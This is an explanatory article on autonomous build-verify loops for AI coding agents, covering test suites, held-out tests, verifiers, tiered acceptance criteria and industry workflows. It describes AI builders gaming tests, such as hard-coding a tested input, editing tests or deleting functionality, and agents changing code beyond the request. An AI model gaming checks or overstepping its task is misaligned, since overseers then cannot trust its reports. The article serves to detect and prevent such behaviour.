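# Autonomous build-verify loops for software: checking that a fix neither games the tests nor breaks earlier work

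## What a build-verify loop is

In a build-verify loop, one AI agent changes a program, checks and other agents decide whether the change is acceptable, and the cycle repeats with little or no human review. An agent here is a language model with tools that let it open and edit the program's files and run commands. It continues until it judges the job finished or something stops it. Most people who use such agents still type a request, read the result and type the next request. In a loop, the outcome of the last round of checks determines what happens next, and a person may review the work only at the end, review just a sample, or never review it.

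An autonomous loop relies heavily on its checks. When a programmer reads every change, a sloppy check does limited harm because the programmer may catch what it missed. Without that review, every bad change that passes the checks stays in the program, and the next change builds on it.

### One pass through the loop

Suppose a small company has an invoicing program that adds up the prices on an invoice's lines, adds 10 percent tax and prints the total. Customers complain that totals are sometimes one cent off. The company's *specification*, a written statement of how the program should behave, requires tax to be 10 percent of the invoice's subtotal, rounded only once, at the end, to the nearest cent.

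The program rounds too early, because it rounds the tax on each line before adding up. On an invoice with two lines of $1.03, the tax on each line is 10.3 cents, which rounds to 10, so the program charges 20 cents of tax and prints $2.26. Under the rule, the tax on $2.06 is 20.6 cents, which rounds to 21, so the total should be $2.27. With two lines of $1.07, the program errs the other way and prints $2.36 instead of $2.35. One-line invoices are always right because the tax is rounded only once.

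A pass starts with *grading*, in which an agent or a script scores the program against written criteria before anything changes. An *acceptance criterion* is a checkable statement, fixed before the work starts, that must hold before the loop accepts a change. Two are enough for this example: every total must follow the tax rule, and every invoice that was correct before must still be correct.

The loop does much of its checking with tests. A *test* is a small piece of code that runs the program on one input and compares the output with the answer the specification requires, and a *test suite* is a collection of tests. Suppose the company's suite has two tests. One checks that an invoice for $10.00 totals $11.00, and the other that an invoice for $20.00 and $5.00 totals $27.50. Both pass despite the bug because neither involves rounding. The loop stores these results as the *baseline*, the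 record of which tests passed, failed or gave unstable results before the change. Without a baseline, nobody could tell later whether a failing test indicates new damage or an old problem.

The next step is to choose a shortfall to work on, in this case the missing cent. A person or an agent turns the complaint into a new test, which requires two lines of $1.03 to total $2.27. The old program fails it. A test that fails on the old code and must pass after the fix is a *fail-to-pass test*. The two older tests are *pass-to-pass tests*, which passed before the fix and must still pass after it. They guard against a *regression*, which is behaviour that worked before a change but no longer does.

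The *builder*, the agent that writes or changes the code, then edits the program. It can run the three tests any number of times as it works, so they are called the *visible tests*. A careful company also keeps a few *held-out tests*, which check the same specification but are never shown to the builder. Two of them come up later. One requires two lines of $1.07 to total $2.35, and the other requires a single line of $1.04 to total $1.14.

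When the builder reports that it has finished, the loop runs both sets of tests and calls a *verifier*, a separate agent that gathers evidence on whether the change is correct but leaves repairs to the builder. The verifier normally starts in a *fresh context*, a new session with none of the builder's conversation, reasoning or notes, so that it doesn't simply inherit the builder's mistakes. If it finds a fault, the most useful thing it can report is a *counterexample*, a minimal, reproducible input or sequence of actions that makes the software violate a criterion. For example, "Two lines of $1.07 give $2.36, should be $2.35" is easier to act on than "Rounding still looks wrong."

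If every criterion holds, the loop accepts the change. The new program replaces the old one, grading starts again, and the loop moves to the next shortfall. Otherwise, the builder gets the counterexample and tries again, up to some limit, after which the loop should stop and call a person. The loop can err by accepting a wrong change (*false acceptance*) or rejecting a correct one (*false rejection*). A badly written test can cause either error. For example, if the new test also required the exact wording of an error message that isn't in the specification, a correct fix could fail.

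### A test suite is only a sample

Suppose the builder gets the main idea right but a detail wrong. It computes the tax on the whole subtotal but always rounds up instead of rounding to the nearest cent, a mistake a person could easily make too.

| Invoice lines | Correct total | Old program | "Round up" fix | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10.00 | $11.00 | $11.00 | $11.00 | visible, pass-to-pass |
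| $20.00 and $5.00 | $27.50 | $27.50 | $27.50 | visible, pass-to-pass |
| $1.03 and $1.03 | $2.27 | $2.26 | $2.27 | visible, fail-to-pass |
| $1.07 and $1.07 | $2.35 | $2.36 | $2.36 | held out |
| $1.04 | $1.14 | $1.14 | $1.15 | held out |

The change passes every visible test but makes the program worse. The fourth row shows that the original bug remains. The fifth shows a regression, because a one-line invoice that the old program got right now comes out a cent too high. If prices end in each digit equally often and an exact half cent rounds up, the old program was wrong on 25% of two-line invoices and never on one-line invoices. The new program is wrong on 40% of each kind.

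More tests would help, but they cannot close the gap. With prices up to $100, there are 10,000 possible one-line invoices and 100 million ways to fill in two lines, and the visible suite covers three cases. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) calls a patch (a change to the code) *plausible* if it passes a particular test suite, and *correct* if the program then behaves as the requirement intends on everything it has to handle. A finite suite samples only some of those cases.

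A second gap lies between the specification and what the company wants. Suppose the tax on a $1.05 invoice is exactly 10.5 cents. "To the nearest cent" doesn't settle whether to round up or down. The accountant surely has a view, but probably never wrote it down. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, treats this as normal in software work. It argues that every verifier is a proxy for human intent, and that people often cannot state everything they expect until a counterexample exposes the omission. The tests stand in for the specification, and the specification stands in for the intent, so a builder can pass the tests without producing what the company wants.

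It can do so by accident, as with the rounding slip, or more crudely. The visible suite doesn't prevent the builder from adding a special case that prints $2.27 whenever the input has two lines of $1.03. This is *gaming the tests*, which means making tests pass without meeting the specification they represent. Research papers call it reward hacking.

Repeated attempts make the problem worse. A loop that retries until the tests pass will keep the first patch that passes, whether or not it is a valid fix. Wu and colleagues note that sampling many candidate patches raises the chance of finding a valid fix, but also of finding a patch that exploits an incomplete judge. Since a loop depends on retrying, the solution has to be a better judge rather than fewer attempts.

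### Where the practice comes from

Researchers were using build-verify loops well before language models could write code. *Automatically Finding Patches Using Genetic Programming* (Weimer, Nguyen and colleagues, 2009) described an automated program repair system later called GenProg. It took a faulty program, a failing test that showed the fault, and some passing tests that represented the behaviour to preserve. It then inserted, deleted and swapped statements more or less at random, favoured the variants that passed more tests, and stopped at the first one that passed them all. It repaired ten programs totalling 63,000 lines, in under 200 seconds on average.

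The same paper gives a small example of the proxy problem. A program for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers gets stuck when the first number is zero. One variant prints the second number and exits. It passes the test that the original program failed, but it no longer computes divisors. For 1071 and 1029 it prints 1029, when the answer is 21. The tests that the original program already passed were included to rule out such variants.

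The tests turned out to be weak protection. GenProg's developers later reported fixes for 55 of 105 defects in a larger set of real programs. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined the patches and found a correct one for only 2 of the 105 defects. Part of the problem was that some checking scripts looked only at whether the program exited without reporting an error. For 37 of the 55 defects, none of the patches gave the right outputs even on the suite's own inputs. Of the 110 patches that did pass, 104 amounted to deleting some functionality. After the researchers added tests that exposed the bad patches, GenProg produced no patches at all.

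Long and Rinard (2016), in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*, examined two later repair systems and found that wrong patches which pass every test are typically orders of magnitude more common than correct ones. Those ratios come from tools that searched through edits mechanically, so they should not be applied to current agents, which write far better candidate patches. But current agents still work under the same acceptance rule, which keeps a patch if the tests pass and is therefore only as reliable as the tests.

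The modern loop dates from July 2025, when the programmer Geoffrey Huntley published the "Ralph Wiggum" technique, a one-line script that repeatedly feeds the same written prompt to a coding agent. Each round starts in a fresh context, and progress is saved only in files. In *A Brief History of Ralph*, the developer Dex (2026) recalls having one such loop write specifications from half a page of notes and another build the program from them, without really reading either. The result was bad, and he later found that the specifications were "way off base". By January 2026, the engineer Addy Osmani (2026) had set out the practice as a routine in *Self-Improving Coding Agents*: pick the next task from a list, implement it, run the tests and other checks, save the change if they pass, update the list, clear the agent's context and repeat.

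Toolmakers built commands for this into their products that spring, and in June 2026 people began calling the practice "loop engineering". How much of it is new remains in dispute. In *Loop Engineering*, Lulla, Nersesyan and colleagues (2026) reviewed what practitioners had written and found that some dismissed it as "a renamed cron job", after the Unix tool that runs commands on a schedule. Practitioners broadly agreed that a good loop needs an independent verifier and a stopping condition that a machine can check, though much of that agreement traces back to the same few posts. None of the writing offered systematic evidence for the claimed benefits. The researchers also searched 36,710 public code repositories and found loops in 217, or about 0.6 percent. This count would miss loops that leave no trace in a repository.

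Names for these loops still vary. Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* (2025) uses "verification loop" for the automatic checks a change must go through. In March 2026 Anthropic described a "planner", a "generator" and an "evaluator", where the generator and the evaluator agree on what "done" means before any coding starts. Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, a guide from the team behind its coding tool Claude Code, defines loops as agents repeating cycles of work until they reach a stop condition, and acknowledges that there are several definitions. "Grade-build-verify" also has no fixed definition. It describes an order of work, and two teams that use the phrase may differ on whether a second agent checks anything.

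Macedo (2026) uses a stricter definition in *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, counting a process as a loop only if the result of one turn changes the next action. An agent told every night to "fix any rounding bugs", with no record of the night before, is a scheduled job. It becomes part of a loop if it also receives the $1.07 counterexample from its last failed attempt.

Feedback informs the next attempt, but the loop can still be wrong when it reports that the work is done. Osmani (2026) warns in *Loop Engineering*, the post that gave the practice its name, that even with a separate verifier "done" is "a claim and not a proof". Before accepting that claim for the invoicing program, someone needs to check that the fix works on invoices no test covers as well as on the one in the complaint, and that it didn't break anything that used to come out right.

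## How working loops are organised

Companies that run these loops on real software use similar checks, but they differ in who starts a run, what may end it and how much a person still decides. Most deliver the builder's work as a *pull request*, a proposed change that stays separate from the main program until a person or an automatic rule *merges* it. A *continuous integration* (CI) system builds the program with the change and runs the tests. Reviewers, whether people or agents, mostly work from the *diff*, the list of lines the change adds and removes.

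### Spotify's background agent

Spotify uses a coding agent for maintenance across thousands of software components. A run that produces no pull request is a minor annoyance, since an engineer can make the change by hand. A pull request that fails CI is worse, because an engineer has to decide whether to rescue half-broken code. Spotify worries most about pull requests that pass CI but are still wrong. Reviewers struggle to spot these among changes to thousands of components.

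A run starts with a prompt describing the change. As the agent edits, it can call a single checking tool. That tool runs several scripts, which Spotify calls verifiers, though they are ordinary programs, not agents. Each script activates when it detects its kind of project. The one for Maven, a Java build tool, activates if the top folder contains a pom.xml file. The agent isn't told what the scripts do or how they work. The tool returns a very short message if the checks pass, and otherwise only the most relevant error lines. The agent therefore doesn't have to operate several build systems, and long test logs stay out of its *context*, the limited amount of text a model can work with at once.

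Hiding the scripts does not hold out the tests. Agents can see the component's code, and some disabled tests that gave unstable results, so they could evidently find and edit tests in the project.

When the agent tries to finish, all the relevant formatting, build and test scripts run, whether or not the agent called them earlier. A language model acting as a judge then compares the diff with the original prompt. Spotify added the judge because some agents went beyond the request, for example by reorganising code that nobody had asked them to touch, and such changes can pass every script. If any of these final checks fails, no pull request opens and the user sees an error message.

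Over thousands of sessions, the judge vetoed about a quarter, and the agent then corrected itself half the time, leaving a veto unresolved in roughly one session in eight. These are Spotify's own counts, without a control group, and they don't show how often the judge was right. Spotify had not yet tested the judge on changes already known to be good or bad, so its rates of false acceptance and false rejection were unknown.

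### How a change gets into Claude Code

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, and it does most of the work on its own program. Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, puts Claude's share of the code at about 90 percent. A change usually starts with an engineer at a laptop or a request to Claude in the chat program Slack, and then goes through these steps:

1. Claude runs the tests, the build and a linter, a program that flags suspicious code. A second agent reads the diff in a fresh context. All of this happens before a pull request exists.
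2. CI runs the tests again on every supported platform. A failure blocks the merge.
3. Several agents search the change for bugs in parallel, and other agents vote on each finding. Only findings with enough votes reach the author, ranked by severity.
4. A separate review looks for security problems. An open finding from either review blocks the merge.
5. A classifier, a model that sorts changes into categories, rates the risk and decides whether the change needs approval from no person, one or two.
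6. A *merge queue* repeats the checks on the latest version of the main program with the change applied. This catches two changes that each pass alone but break the program together.
7. Anthropic's employees get the new behaviour first, usually behind a switch that can turn it off at once. Wider release follows in stages, while the author and an engineer on call watch for trouble.

@IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」*, a summary in the Japanese trade press, gives examples of the risk levels. Documentation, wording and features for internal use can merge without a person if the automatic reviews pass. Ordinary product changes need one approval, as do changes to sensitive areas such as the automatic updater. Changes to the riskiest code need two. The team does not yet have a way to tighten these rules automatically when more changes start to go wrong, and its engineers want one before they let more changes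 merge without a person.

The team also had to reduce the number of rounds its reviewing agents took. One pull request went through more than fifty rounds of review and repair in a single night. When the engineers traced the lines that the reviewer kept flagging, they found that about 59 percent had been there since the first review, so the reviewer had been finding old bugs a few at a time. After the team changed the rules for repeat reviews, which now include a limit of three rounds, the share of internal pull requests that passed in one round rose from 65 to 78 percent, according to @IT. The share that needed five or more fell from 8.9 to 1.5 percent. A reviewer that raised fewer objections could produce the same improvement while missing real bugs, so the team runs the reviewer every day against past changes that caused incidents or had to be undone, and measures how many of the known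 bugs it catches.

From June to September 2026, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share that the team reverted (undid after merging) fell by more than 40 percent. This is encouraging, but it is the team's own before-and-after comparison, with no control group. A better model or a larger proportion of small, safe changes could have lowered the share even if the review process had no effect. Reverts also count only the faults that somebody noticed. The total number of reverts may even have risen. If merges exactly doubled and the share fell by exactly 40 percent, the team would have reverted 20 percent more changes than before.

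An outside developer, paddo (2026), in *Claude Reviewing Claude*, objects that every reviewer in this process is the same model, so the votes are not independent. In his own logs, he found 51 cases in which another company's model had reviewed a change after Claude had. In 29 of them, the second model found a serious bug that Claude then confirmed. He admits that the count is rough. Some changes gained new code between the two reviews, and one large pull request supplied 12 of the 29 cases. He also did not compare these results with a second review by Claude, so part of the benefit may come from reviewing the code twice.

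### What lets the agent stop

Left alone, a builder agent stops when the work looks finished to it. Claude Code has several tools that take this decision away from the builder before a change reaches a pull request, and they differ in how much evidence the decision is based on.

A *goal condition* is the easiest to set up. The user types a condition, and the agent starts working towards it. Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* explains that after each turn, a small, fast model receives the condition and the conversation so far and returns a verdict with a short reason. If the verdict is "not yet met", the agent starts another turn with the reason as guidance. If it is "met" or "impossible", the run ends. A run can also end because the account is out of credit or the model is unavailable, and it pauses if the agent goes several turns without using any tool. A user who finds the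 agent stopped therefore has to read the recorded verdict before assuming success.

The judging model can't run commands or open files. For the invoicing program, the condition might be "all invoice tests pass and no test file has changed". The builder would have to run the tests and list the changed files in the conversation. If it then edited the rounding code again, the earlier passing result would still be in the conversation, and the judging model would have to recognise that it was out of date. OpenAI has a similar feature in its coding agent, Codex, and advises users to name one objective, one stopping condition and the commands that prove progress.

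A *stop hook*, a script that runs whenever the agent tries to end its turn, rests on firmer evidence because it can run the tests itself instead of reading a report of the results. If they fail, the agent has to continue. Spotify uses this mechanism to run its checks before a pull request. However, Anthropic's *Best practices* notes that Claude Code overrides the hook and ends the turn after eight consecutive blocks. A team that wants to rule out merging a failing change should repeat the check outside the session, for example in CI.

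The last of these tools is a *verifier subagent*, a separate agent that the builder's session starts for one job. It sees the diff and the criteria but not the reasoning behind the change. Anthropic's *Give Claude a feedback loop* distinguishes it from the tests, which the builder may run any number of times as it works. The subagent gives a final check once the builder judges the work finished. Anthropic warns that a reviewer told to look for gaps will usually report some even in sound work, and recommends limiting it to gaps that affect correctness or the stated requirements.

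Some members of the Claude Code team run several such checks in sequence, according to Anthropic's *Building verification loops in Claude Code with skills* (2026). They first run a search for bugs, then a step that simplifies the diff, then a test of the whole program's behaviour, and finally a design check if the change affects what users see. The order matters because simplifying the diff edits the code, so a behaviour test run before that step would not cover the edited version.

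In Claude Managed Agents, a user writes a rubric, and a separate grader with its own context scores the agent's output against it and says what needs to change. The agent then tries again. Osmani's *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification* (2026) cites internal tests in which a separate grader raised task success by up to 10 points, though those tests involved generating structured files, not repairing software. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) reports gains of 8.4 percent for Word documents and 10.1 percent for PowerPoint files.

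Unlike the fall in reverts, this result comes from a comparison with what Anthropic calls a standard prompting loop. But the agent got a written rubric, specific feedback and further attempts together, and any of these could help without a separate grader. Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents*, the announcement Osmani links to, credits the 10 points to the product as a whole and describes Claude as evaluating itself. So the figure is decent evidence for checking work against explicit criteria, but weak evidence on how much using a separate grader adds or how much a grader would help with bug fixes.

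### Google's grading cycle

Google's *Driving the Agent Quality Flywheel from Your Coding Agent* (Melnyk and Dai, 2026) describes a cycle in which the coding agent, automatic optimiser or person that proposes a fix must never grade it. Melnyk and Dai argue that an optimiser that grades itself learns to game the measure. The software being fixed is itself an AI agent whose answers vary from run to run, so the cycle uses scored conversations in place of the tests an ordinary program would have.

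The developer or the coding agent collects test scenarios. The agent under test works through them, and a separate evaluation service grades the results. The service uses language models to write a rubric for each case, check the conversation against it and take a majority vote over several samples. The coding agent reads the verdicts to learn why cases failed, proposes a targeted fix, then runs and grades the scenarios again to compare them with the baseline. The cycle repeats until the scores reach the quality targets. Google does not call this loop autonomous, because a person approves what the coding agent proposes.

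In the worked example, a developer worried that a travel-planning agent ignored customers who changed their minds halfway through. The coding agent planned 25 simulated conversations and a special measure of whether the final answer reflected the change. On the first pass, the travel agent ignored the change in 21 percent of the graded cases. In three of the four failures, it had stored the new date or booking correctly but repeated the old one to the customer. Its instructions did not tell it to compare its final answer with the customer's latest message. After the fix, the rate fell to 5 percent.

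The built-in graders also flagged the problem, but in one case the conversation still scored 0.80 because it passed the other four criteria. Anyone watching only the overall score would have missed the failure, which is a good reason to count important failures separately.

The improvement is weak evidence. With at most 25 conversations, a fall from 21 to 5 percent means a drop from four failures to one. The result comes from Google's own demonstration, which had no control group. The cycle also retests the fix on the scenarios that prompted it, so a team needs held-out conversations as well to find out whether the fix works more widely. Melnyk and Dai advise trusting the change between runs more than any single score.

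The separation is also less complete than the rule suggests. The coding agent that would propose the fix also chose the measures and wrote the special rubric. A separate service applied that rubric, but the agent still had some influence over its own score, which makes the developer's prior approval of the plan important.

### Repairing security flaws

Security repair is harder because a bad patch can leave a vulnerability open while everyone believes it is closed. Google DeepMind (2025) built an agent called CodeMender to repair security flaws. A run can begin with a *fuzzer*, a program that feeds software huge numbers of unusual inputs until it crashes. Google's *From finding to fixing* describes how OSS-Fuzz, the company's free fuzzing service for open-source projects, passes the crash details and surrounding source code directly to CodeMender. The agent then analyses the flaw and explores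 the paths through the code.

A crash is a good starting point for a loop because the input that caused it works as a ready-made fail-to-pass test. Google Cloud, which now offers CodeMender to customers, also uses working exploits to confirm that attackers could use a flaw. Stopping the crash isn't enough, because a patch can do that by deleting the feature that crashed, much as many of GenProg's patches passed their tests by removing functionality.

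CodeMender's checks on each patch therefore include more fuzzing, analysis of the code with and without running it, and *differential testing*, which compares the behaviour of two versions on the same inputs. A language model also judges whether a changed function still does the same job. If the model finds a difference, the agent revises the patch. SiliconANGLE (2025) adds that the final checks cover correctness, coding style and regressions. In the original research system, a human researcher reviewed every patch before submitting it to the open-source project, whose maintainers decided whether to accept it.

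TechRadar's *DeepMind's latest AI tool wants to detect and repair software vulnerabilities* quotes the developers as saying that open-source projects accepted 72 of CodeMender's security fixes in six months, including projects with as many as 4.5 million lines of code. This shows that CodeMender can produce patches that experts want, but not how far anyone could trust it without them. Judging that would require knowing how many patches the human reviewers rejected after the automatic checks had passed them, and how many of the 72 later proved wrong. The published total includes neither figure. This result, too, is reported by the operator and has no control group.

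### Deciding whether to build at all

A request can be mistaken, and a builder told to fix a bug that doesn't exist may well change something anyway. *Creating a Software Factory*, a course from the web hosting company Vercel, addresses this with an agent called the Investigator. The course's example project is a small notification library. When someone files a bug report or a request, a model classifies it and ordinary code chooses the route. The Investigator then tests the claim against the program before the builder changes anything.

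One of the course's four example requests is a complaint that the library delivers empty messages. The library already rejects them, so the run records the evidence and ends without changing any code. Another is too vague about how retries should work, so the system asks a question. A third would change the library's public interface, so the system waits for a person's approval. The fourth is a report that uppercase channel names fail, and it is the only one that leads to a fix without a question or an approval first. The Investigator reproduces the bug, and the builder then repairs it. A verifier then checks the result in a fresh context, using the actual diff rather than the builder's account of it. The system may open a draft pull request, but a person merges it. This is a teaching example without performance figures, but the Investigator is easy to copy. Because nobody can write a fail-to-pass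 test for a bug that doesn't exist, a team that already requires one gets much of the benefit.

A loop can also begin without any request. In a design that Anthropic teaches, a plain script checks a measurement every hour, such as the rate of server errors, and compares it with the average of the last 30 days. It expresses the difference in *standard deviations*, a measure of how far readings usually stray from that average. If a reading is more than one standard deviation above the average, the script only logs it. Above two, the script starts an agent that may investigate but change nothing. Above three, the agent may open a pull request or run a procedure that a person approved in advance, such as restoring the previous release. The agent's options are limited even there because a steady measurement would pass the third threshold by chance about once a month. The person responsible for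 the service then reads the agent's diagnosis and decides whether to fix the cause now, schedule the work or dismiss the alarm.

### The workflows side by side

| Workflow | What starts a run | Main checks | What ends a run | Where a person decides | Operator's figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotify | A prompt | Formatting, build and test scripts, then a model that judges the diff | A pull request, or an error message if a check fails | Reviewing the pull request | Judge vetoes about 25% of sessions and half of those recover; no control group |
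| Claude Code team | An engineer or a Slack request | Tests, fresh-context review, CI, bug and security reviews, merge queue | Every blocking check passes and the change has its approvals | No, one or two approvals, depending on risk | Merges more than doubled, reverted share down over 40%; no control group |
| Google's grading cycle | A developer's concern | Separate model graders, comparison with the baseline | Scores reach the quality targets | Approving the plan and the fixes | Ignored changes down from 21% to 5% in one small example; no control group |
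| CodeMender | A security flaw, for example a crash | Fuzzing, code analysis, differential testing, model judge | The patch passes the checks and goes to human review | Reviewing every patch, then accepting it into the project | 72 fixes accepted in six months; no control group |
| Vercel's course | A bug report or request | Investigator tests the claim, verifier tests the change | A draft pull request, a question, a rejected claim or a wait for approval | Public interface changes and every merge | None |

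The Claude Code team goes furthest in removing people from the loop, letting low-risk changes merge without human approval. It also has the most ways to undo a mistake, including a staged release and an off switch. A company that copied the automatic merging without these safeguards would take a much larger risk, even with the same checks.

In *Designing Software for Software Factories*, Shrivu proposes judging an autonomous loop by how long a request takes, how much feedback people have to give and how often a job falls back to a human-led process. These are sensible measures of efficiency, but a loop could improve on all three by accepting more wrong changes. The Claude Code team guards against this by tracking reverts and incidents alongside the human time saved, to tell whether people are spending less time on the software or have only moved from reviewing changes to repairing them.

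## Grading the starting point and setting acceptance criteria in tiers

A loop needs its baseline and acceptance criteria before the builder starts. If they are left until afterwards, the baseline will already include the change, and the criteria will tend to describe whatever the builder produced.

### Before any code changes

Preparation starts with reproducing the fault. For the invoicing program, an agent or a person runs the current version on two lines of $1.03 and confirms that the total is a cent short. This check becomes the fail-to-pass test, and it has to fail on the old code because of the missing cent. A test that fails because of a misspelled filename will pass once someone corrects the spelling, even if the tax is still wrong. If the fault doesn't appear, the run should end there, as it did in Vercel's course when the Investigator looked into the complaint about empty messages.

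Next, the baseline should record the exact versions of the program and its libraries, the commands that ran the tests, and the result of every test by name. Suppose the company's suite now has 200 tests, and 198 pass both before and after a change. The change may have fixed two failures and broken two other tests, which a count alone would not show. It also helps to store the program's totals for a few hundred past invoices and mark which ones follow the tax rule, so that later checks don't preserve incorrect totals.

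Some tests pass and fail on the same code because they depend on timing, the network or the order in which they run. One run of the suite rarely exposes them. A test that fails at random one time in ten will pass a single baseline run 90 percent of the time, ten runs in a row about 35 percent of the time, and thirty in a row about 4 percent of the time. Repeated runs are usually worth the machine time, because three such tests among the blocking criteria would reject a correct change 27 percent of the time.

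The baseline should mark these tests as unstable, and they should not block anything until someone repairs them. The behaviour they cover goes unchecked in the meantime, so if one of them covers something important, such as tax, it should be repaired before the change is made. The marking has to be based on runs of the old code. Otherwise, a builder whose change broke a test could excuse the failure by calling the test unstable.

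Once those records are in place, an agent can draft the criteria from the specification and the complaint, but someone else should look for flaws in them before they are frozen.

### Testing the criteria themselves

In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026) present a benchmark for comparing models on a fixed set of 100 programming tasks, each with its own grader. Before releasing a task, they ran its grader on the untouched program, the same program with only a comment added, and the task author's solution. The solution had to pass every criterion, and the other two versions had to fail every one. Many tasks also came with control patches. Thirty had cheating patches that the grader must reject, 42 had lazy ones that must score low, and 35 had alternative correct solutions that must pass.

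A loop rarely has a correct solution at this point, since producing one is the builder's job, but wrong solutions are easy to write. For the invoicing program, they could be a patch that changes nothing, the fix that always rounds up, and the special case for two lines of $1.03. The three visible tests from the original example catch only the patch that changes nothing. A team that ran the tests against these wrong solutions before starting the loop would see that it needed more test cases.

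Criteria can also be too strict. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark by Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, in which open-source maintainers write the criteria for their own projects. Each task's author first plays a lazy or hostile programmer and tries to get a bad solution accepted, then writes a valid solution unlike the official one to see whether the criteria wrongly reject it. People are likely to skip the second step. *Bounded Loops* (2026) reports that people who write automatic checks document where a check is too permissive but do not notice where it is too strict. It recommends measuring a check against defects that its author did not write.

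A strict criterion is especially wasteful if the builder cannot know about it. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a cleaned-up version of a coding benchmark, engineers required each instruction to state any behaviour that the reference solution adds and a hidden test checks, but not how to implement it. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours on 200 suspect tasks, discarding 89, editing 68 and leaving 43 alone. To validate a rewritten instruction, an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution wrote code from the new text, and the project kept the edit only if that code passed the hidden tests. A loop can adapt this method by giving the criteria to an agent in a fresh context and asking what it would build.

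The rule is compatible with held-out tests because the builder needs to know only that every total must follow the tax rule, not that someone will try two lines of $1.07.

Finally, the criteria may contradict each other. Suppose an old test requires two lines of $1.03 to total $2.26 because somebody copied the program's own output into it years ago. No builder can satisfy both that test and the new one. *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) looks for such conflicts before the builder runs. Without seeing the tests, one agent translates the task description into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Another agent translates the tests, and a third connects the two translations. If the translated tests contradict the translated description, a proof in Lean can confirm it.

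They tested this on tasks whose tests they had deliberately corrupted. With GPT-5.6 Sol, SpecGuard wrongly cleared 8.1 percent of the conflicted tasks, while the same model cleared 39.8 percent when simply asked to inspect each task and vote. But SpecGuard also gave no verdict on 34.9 percent of the conflicted tasks and raised false alarms on 6.0 percent of sound ones, against 2.3 percent for the vote. It recognised nine of 22 real conflicts from public projects. The proof covers only the translations, and a manual audit found 52 of 60 faithful to the original. Few teams will set up Lean for a rounding bug, but the result is a warning against trusting a model that is simply asked whether the tests look consistent and says yes.

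Once the criteria have passed all these checks, the loop stores them with the tests and the baseline under one version number, and every later check uses that version.

### Three meanings of "tier"

Teams sort their checks into tiers, but they use the word for three different things.

Each criterion's tier determines what happens when it fails. If a *blocking* criterion fails, the loop rejects the change regardless of what else it achieves. A *required* criterion must also hold before the loop accepts the change, but failing it means the work is unfinished rather than harmful, so the builder keeps the work and continues. A person may agree to move a required criterion to a later job. The loop records the result of an *advisory* criterion but does not delay the change because of it.

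*Tiers by running time* determine the order of the checks. Checks take anywhere from seconds to hours, so it makes sense to find a misplaced bracket before starting an hour-long test. GitLab, whose platform hosts code and runs CI, advises running anything that a fixed rule can settle as close to the moment of writing as possible. A violation that takes seconds to fix in the editor causes an interruption and another round if it is found in review. The practitioners' guide Agents Playbook adds that if the checks that run before each saved change are slow, agents use the option to skip them.

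*Tiers by risk* determine how much checking a whole change gets. For example, the Claude Code team uses a classifier to decide how many people must approve a change. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, take the idea from DO-178C, a standard for critical software that requires more verification, and more independent verification, at higher software levels. They suggest that examples might be enough for a formatting utility, while a rule about who may read a document should come with proof that the tests fail if any access check is removed.

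Confusing these meanings leads to bad decisions. Suppose the test that sends an invoice through the whole program takes an hour, so the team moves it to a nightly run to avoid slowing the builder down. Changes now merge before the test runs, and a failure produces a message instead of a rejection. The team meant only to change when the test runs, but it has turned a blocking criterion into an advisory one.

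A change's risk tier should depend on what it can damage, and the number of lines is a poor guide to that. GitLab describes an infrastructure company that gives small changes a lighter review and sends larger or security-sensitive ones through the full set of reviewers. That is reasonable for most code, but the rounding fix is a one-line edit that affects the total on every invoice.

### A tiered list for the invoicing program

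Suppose the company has found that the rounding fault affects printed invoices, emailed invoices, credit notes, the data export and the monthly tax report. Its criteria might look like this:

| Tier | What must hold | How to check it | If it fails | Typical cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Integrity of the checks | Tests, expected results and checking scripts match the frozen copies; every old test ran; the new tests fail on the old code | Compare files and test names with the baseline; run the new tests on the old version | Blocking | Seconds |
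| 2. The fix itself | All five outputs follow the tax rule | Five fail-to-pass tests | Required | Seconds |
| 3. Earlier behaviour | Every old test that passed reliably still passes; every stored total that was right is still right | Run them and compare with the baseline | Blocking | Minutes |
| 4. Held-out and end-to-end behaviour | Invoices that the builder has never seen come out right; an invoice typed into the real program reaches the customer with the right total | Held-out tests; a run of the whole program | Blocking if the old program got it right, otherwise required | Minutes to an hour |
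| 5. Scope | The change touches only the tax calculation and its tests | Limits on files and changed lines | Required | Seconds |
| 5. Code quality | The code is readable and follows the project's style | A linter and a reviewing model | Advisory | Seconds to minutes |

The integrity checks come first because later results are meaningless if the tests have changed. They include confirming that every old test ran, since a script that looks only for failures will treat an empty result as success. *Bounded Loops* describes a measuring tool that handled one kind of check and silently returned nothing for the others, a fault that affected 24 loops. It is safer to refuse by default whatever the loop couldn't check. Integrity checks can also cover where a solution came from. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that this version of Cognition's benchmark gives zero to runs flagged for consulting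 sources that contained the solution.

Tier 4 treats the two held-out invoices differently. The old program already got the invoice with two lines of $1.07 wrong, so if its total is wrong, the builder only has to keep working. If the total is wrong on the invoice with a single line of $1.04, the change is rejected.

A useful test from *DoGBench*, a benchmark for software documentation (Liu, Silva and colleagues, 2026), is to put a criterion in the blocking tier only if failing it would be enough, on its own, to send the work back. About a quarter of the benchmark's 3,273 criteria met that standard. Reviewers from different projects disagreed about the lower priorities, some caring about style and others about completeness, and Liu and colleagues gave up on finding weights that would suit everyone.

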